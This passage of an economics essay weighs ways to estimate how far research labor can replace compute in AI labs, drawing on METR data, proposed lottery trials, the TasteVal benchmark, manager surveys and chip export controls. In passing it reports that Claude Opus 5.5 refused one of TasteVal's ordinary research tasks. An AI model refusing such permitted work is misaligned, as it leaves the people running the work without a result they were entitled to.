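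Slow reallocation would have the same effect as a steep cost. Perhaps Anthropic wanted more research compute but took months to shift it from other uses. AI would account for 80% of the combined gain only if the company had made less than a third of the full expansion after a year. If it had made half, AI's share would be 57%. According to Barlark, Tadepalli would be "shocked" if frontier labs were not adjusting their compute constantly. Labs surely pay attention to this decision, but they can't reallocate chips they have promised to customers.

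### Credit for compute that AI made worth buying

METR and Tadepalli may also be answering different questions. Without AI, Anthropic would have had less reason to expand research compute, so one can also credit AI with the added compute's contribution. METR's 80% figure may then be right even if research compute grew a great deal. Barlark reports that Tadepalli considers this a possible reading of the figure.

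Both accountings are legitimate, but they serve different purposes. The compute that AI made worth buying is relevant to the question of how much slower Anthropic would be without AI, but not to the question of what happens if AI keeps improving while research compute stays capped. Tadepalli seems to be asking the second question, since he argues that his result favors regulations that restrict research compute. That is also the question σ helps answer.

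The choice matters for Anthropic's own safety policy. According to Cotra, the policy's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress requires a doubling that is plausibly due to AI automating research and not to an acceleration in compute or other inputs. Research compute that grew because AI made it more useful could count as either an effect of automation or an acceleration in inputs. Some of the extra compute may have been unrelated to researchers' productivity, for instance if booming sales paid for it. Even the broader accounting would not credit that compute to AI's use as a research tool.

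### The error in σ

An analyst who overlooks the extra research compute credits its effects to labor. This overstates what labor can do alone and biases the estimate of σ toward substitution.

Suppose the true σ is 0.5 and the weights in the CES formula are 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. AI quadruples research labor and the lab adds 50% to its research compute, so research effort rises 2.3-fold. An analyst who knows the weights but believes that compute stayed on trend needs a σ of 1.4 to explain the same rise, so strong complements look like substitutes. If the analyst also estimates the weights, some of the error may show up as too large a weight on labor, which also exaggerates what automated researchers could do with fixed compute.

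Cotra's figures show how much this could matter at Anthropic. She suggests that keeping up the faster pace, now that the easier ideas are gone, may require a labor speedup of around 10 times. With equal weights and σ = 1, that corresponds to about 3.2 times the research effort on the old trend. She observes that this fits informal reports by Anthropic staff, who put their speedup at about 12 times. One can turn the comparison around and ask which σ makes the reported speedup produce the required effort:

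| Speedup in labor | Research compute relative to trend | σ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | On trend | 0.9 |
| 12 times | Twice the trend | 0.4 |
| 6 times | On trend | 3 |

None of these is a serious estimate. If research compute was at twice its trend, the implied ceiling on research effort falls from hundreds of times today's level to less than twice. If staff overstate their speedup by a factor of two, the ceiling disappears. They may well overstate it, since Greenblatt put the comparable speedup at about 1.55 when Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from its Mythos Preview model.

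The figures limit how far Tadepalli's argument can go. In the CES formula, effort grows at least as much as the slower-growing input. If labor became 12 times as productive and effort rose 3.2-fold, research compute was at most 3.2 times its trend, whatever σ is. For compute to have grown in proportion to labor, the staff's 12-fold figure would have to be almost four times too high.

### Data that could test σ

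Tadepalli's correction can't test σ, because Greenblatt's formula fixes it at 1. A more general formula would not help if labor and compute grew in proportion, since every σ would then give the same 55–45 split. Tadepalli says the headline result doesn't depend on the equation used. That makes the conclusion about credit more robust, but it also means the conclusion contains no information about σ.

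Interviews have a similar limitation. One Anthropic researcher, quoted by Barlark, reports being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute" and no longer on code. This doesn't show that labor and compute are complements, because more productive labor makes an extra unit of compute more valuable at any σ short of perfect substitution. Researchers would therefore ask for more chips even if σ were 2.

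Internal records could provide more evidence. An analyst would first need monthly figures for research compute, starting before October 2025 and separate from final training runs and the compute that runs AI agents. Those figures would settle whether research compute rose above its trend, which Tadepalli's objection depends on. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how labs allocate their compute and includes a snapshot of the company's own allocation. A snapshot can't show a change in trend, so Anthropic would have to publish the figures regularly.

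Estimating σ would also take a measure of the labor speedup that doesn't come from progress itself. Cotra's 4 to 9 times doesn't qualify, because she derived it from the pace of progress by assuming σ = 1. Lastly, the ratio of labor to compute has to change a lot. With Greenblatt's weights and compute held on trend, research effort would rise as follows:

| σ | Labor speedup of 2 times | Labor speedup of 10 times |
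|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

No available measure of progress could distinguish these values of σ at a twofold speedup, but even a rough one might at a tenfold speedup. The most useful records would therefore come from teams whose compute stayed on trend while AI made their staff much faster. The analyst would still need to know why those teams got no compute beyond the trend. If managers withheld it because the work looked unpromising, slow progress would look like a compute bottleneck and bias the estimate toward complementarity. Assigning compute at random would avoid this problem.

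## Experiments, surveys and outside shocks

Random assignment would remove most of the biases described so far. If a lottery decided which teams got more chips, a team's compute would be unrelated to how promising its work looked. Teams working in the same months would face the same chip prices, published ideas and enthusiasm for scaling, so a shared trend could not be mistaken for an effect of the inputs. If the lottery also assigned researchers to teams, the most able people would no longer cluster on teams with more compute.

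*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists such a trial as the ideal, though expensive, evidence on how well labor replaces experimental compute, and calls the existing estimate by Whitfill and Wu inconclusive. It also proposes two cheaper versions of the trial. A lab could vary the amount of AI labor instead of human labor, or ask managers how much more progress they would make with more of each input.

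### Four groups of teams

The smallest useful trial has four groups of teams, each with one or two units of each input. This table gives a name to each group's average progress:

| | One unit of compute | Two units of compute |
|---|---|---|
| One unit of labor | Y | Y_K |
| Two units of labor | Y_L | Y_LK |

Suppose progress is proportional to F^λ, where F is research effort in the CES formula and λ measures returns to scale. Doubling both inputs doubles F whatever σ is, so it multiplies progress by 2^λ. Only the two groups with a lopsided mix depend on σ. The comparison that reveals it is

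I = ln(Y_LK/Y) − ln(Y_L/Y) − ln(Y_K/Y),

which is the log gain from doubling both inputs minus the log gains from doubling each one alone. With equal weights and λ = 1, the results would be:

| σ | Gain from doubling one input | Gain from doubling both | I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 41% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 46% | 100% | −0.06 |

A positive I means that labor and compute are complements, and a negative I means that they are substitutes. This test requires logarithms because, in plain percentages, the gain from doubling both inputs is larger than the sum of the gains from doubling each alone (100% against 92%) even when the inputs are substitutes with a σ of 2. A lab that finds chips more useful to bigger teams therefore has not shown that the inputs are complements.

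The sign of I puts σ above or below 1 for any positive λ, but its size depends on returns to scale as well. For small changes,

ρ ≈ −I/[λγ(1 − γ)(ln 2)²].

A lab can estimate λ from the group that gets twice as much of both inputs, and γ from the difference between the gains from doubling each input alone. If it left out the group with both inputs doubled to save money, it would have to guess λ, and its estimate of σ would depend on that guess. Suppose doubling either input alone raises progress by 33%. Then σ is 0.5 if doubling both would double progress, but 1 if doubling both would raise progress by only 78% because larger teams duplicate more work.

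Even a perfectly run trial of this kind would need about 185 teams per group, or 740 in all, to distinguish a σ of 0.5 from a σ of 1 if progress typically varies by about 40% between teams for reasons unrelated to their inputs. Quadrupling the inputs instead of doubling them would cut the total to about 50.

### What a lottery can't fix

A three-month trial measures only the adjustments teams can make in that time. A team that suddenly doubles in size needs time to divide up its work and learn to use its chips differently, so a short trial pushes the estimate toward complementarity.

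Teams also talk to each other, and if a team with few chips can copy the results of a team with many, the estimate moves toward substitution, as it does when labs short of compute copy their rivals. Informal loans of chips instead pull the estimate toward 1, whether the true σ is above or below 1. If loans halve the intended gap in compute (in logs), a true σ of 0.5 is estimated as about 0.58.

Scale is harder to deal with because no lab would assign frontier training runs at random. A trial would have to cover research that fits on modest hardware, though that may be a good deal of research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites Barnett's finding that about half of the innovations in the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 models took less computing capacity to develop than eight Nvidia H100 chips provide. But those innovations are known successes, and a lab choosing among a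 hundred ideas that all look good on eight chips may still need large runs to find out which ones work at scale. A small trial would not measure the compute those runs use. Ho and Whitfill, who also want labs to randomize compute budgets, acknowledge that testing ideas at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run.

People can also undermine random assignment by refusing to take part. METR (2026) described a trial that went wrong, in which it paid software developers to submit tasks from their own projects and randomly assigned the tasks to be done with or without AI. The trial began in August 2025 with 57 developers and covered more than 800 tasks. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those surveyed, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none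 of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

In METR's later trial, developers who had taken part in the earlier one worked 18% faster with AI, and new recruits 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, since the people and tasks missing from the trial were the ones AI helped most.

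A labor–compute trial could go wrong in the same way. Researchers who expect to lose the lottery might keep their most compute-hungry projects out of it. The remaining projects would be those where labor can most easily replace compute, which would bias the estimate toward substitution. A lab could prevent this by fixing the list of projects before the draw and counting unfinished ones as failures. It could also set the tasks itself, but they would resemble a benchmark more than the lab's ordinary research.

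### AI researchers as test subjects

AI systems rarely, if ever, turn down assignments because they dislike the conditions, and copies of the same model are equally able. They also cost much less than human researchers. The benchmark in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) shows what a trial with AI systems might look like. It measures experimental taste, meaning skill at designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them.

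The benchmark has eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. The researcher, either a person or a model, describes each experiment in words. A fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. Each attempt gets up to 40 hours on that chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. They compared how much compute the model and the expert needed to reach the same score.

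By this measure, Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. It refused one of the tasks, so its result is based on the other seven.

Better judgment can therefore replace a good deal of experimental compute, at least on tasks of this size. One way is to skip experiments whose results are predictable. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results, the best models closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

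The 2.3 reflects the quality of labor, though, not its quantity. Every attempt had one researcher, and nobody tested whether two would have needed less compute than one. In the CES formula with productivity terms, better taste raises A_K, the useful work that each unit of compute does. That raises the ceiling on research effort, which is twice today's level at a σ of 0.5 and equal weights. If better judgment made every experiment 2.3 times as productive, the ceiling would rise to 4.6 times today's level with no new chips. A low σ therefore doesn't rule out large gains from smarter researchers, and a high TasteVal score is compatible with any σ.

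There are reasons to be careful about applying the 2.3 to a lab:

- Each human attempt cost $9,123 on average, of which the chip accounted for at most $100. Compute was about 1% of the cost, compared with perhaps two thirds of research spending at OpenAI.
- The multiplier measures time saved on one chip. A lab running thousands of experiments at once might save less, or more.
- Late in an attempt, many extra hours of computing may barely improve the score. A small advantage in design then saves a lot of compute that was not worth much.
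- The tasks come with a clear, quick measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to establish the difference.

One of their side experiments comes closer to varying the quantity of labor. They made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had ended. Its compute efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, with an interval of 0.86 to 2.18, and the total cost of a run rose by 53%. If the effect is real, it gives the rate at which thinking replaces compute at one mix of the two. Estimating σ would require knowing how that rate changes as the mix changes.

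A modified TasteVal could measure this. Let K₁ be the compute that a small research team needs to reach some score, and K₂ the compute that a larger team needs to reach the same score. Equal scores mean equal effort, and the CES formula then implies that K₁^ρ − K₂^ρ is the same at every score. With equal weights, doubling the labor would save this much compute:

| σ | Saving when the small team uses 1 unit of compute | Saving when it uses 3 units |
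|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 60% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 66% | 42% |

If the inputs are complements, extra labor saves a larger share of compute when compute is plentiful, and if they are substitutes, it saves a smaller share. Because this method compares only attempts with the same score, it doesn't require λ. It also doesn't require knowing exactly how much more labor the larger team has, which helps when the labor consists of tokens. The existing runs can't be used this way because a model keeps thinking as its computing hours add up, so the two inputs grow together. New runs would need separate limits on thinking and on chip time.

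Such runs are affordable. At TasteVal's average cost per attempt, 740 attempts would cost about $210,000 with Claude Opus 5.5 and $6.8 million with human experts. The lab would again have to keep the chips that run the AI researchers separate from experimental compute. The answer would apply to AI labor and might not hold for people, but most forecasts of a software intelligence explosion are about AI labor.

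### Asking managers

The survey in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has three questions about how much more progress a manager would make with twice the researchers and the same compute, twice the compute and the same researchers, or twice as much of both. The answers fill in the four-group table, with the manager's current team as the baseline. Because the questions are about progress, the lab's reasons for buying its chips and the price it paid don't matter.

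The trouble is that σ depends on small differences between the answers. Suppose a manager expects 30% more progress from twice the researchers and 40% more from twice the compute. The third answer then determines σ:

| Gain from doubling both | How a manager might arrive at it | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | Adding the first two answers | about 4 |
| 82% | Compounding the first two answers | 1 |
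| 100% | Assuming that twice the inputs give twice the progress | 0.55 |

All three are reasonable survey answers, but they lead to opposite conclusions about compute bottlenecks. Adding percentages pushes the conclusion toward substitution, while assuming that progress doubles pushes it toward complementarity if larger teams duplicate work.

General optimism does less harm, because if a manager inflates all three log gains by the same proportion, I and λ rise together and σ stays the same. Lobbying is more of a worry, because a manager who wants chips may exaggerate what compute would do on its own, which lowers I and pushes the estimate toward substitution. Exaggerating the value of new hires has the same effect.

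Surveys about AI tools show how inaccurate such answers can be. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value of their work. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times for three versions of the question, and 3 times for a question about speed. METR had intended two of the versions to produce roughly equal answers, but they didn't. In an earlier trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity instead of individual researchers, and defining the question more carefully.

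Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that errors in self-reports can also change over time. People may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. They may also stop counting a task as part of their job after AI takes it over, which would remove the gain from the survey. Repeating the three questions every year might therefore not show how σ was changing.

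The hypotheticals are vague as well. "Twice the researchers" could mean new graduates who need training or copies of the current team, and they could arrive next month or in three years, after the lab has reorganized. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers considered a world with abundant AI labor but limited compute, and suggested that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster. Treated as ceilings on research effort, with equal weights and λ = 1, those figures imply a σ between 0.5 and 0.8. But the researchers stressed their uncertainty, and part of the speedup they had in mind came from better experimental design and fewer bugs. Those are gains in the quality of labor, so attributing the whole speedup to quantity biases the estimate of σ upward.

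### Chip export controls

Governments sometimes change the price of compute for reasons unrelated to any lab's research plans. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China on national-security grounds, which made compute scarcer for Chinese labs than for American ones. The controls are therefore a more attractive instrument than local wages, which may rise with enthusiasm for AI. But labs that stockpiled chips beforehand would not have to cut their compute immediately, and smuggling keeps the true cost of chips below what the rules imply. Either way, compute per researcher falls less than the apparent price change would predict, which biases an input-choice estimate toward complementarity. Labs short of chips can also copy results, which biases an output regression toward substitution. Epoch AI notes that several labs followed OpenAI's first reasoning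 model within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. The controls can't serve as an instrument in Whitfill and Wu's data, because their only Chinese lab, DeepSeek, enters the sample in 2023, after the restrictions began.
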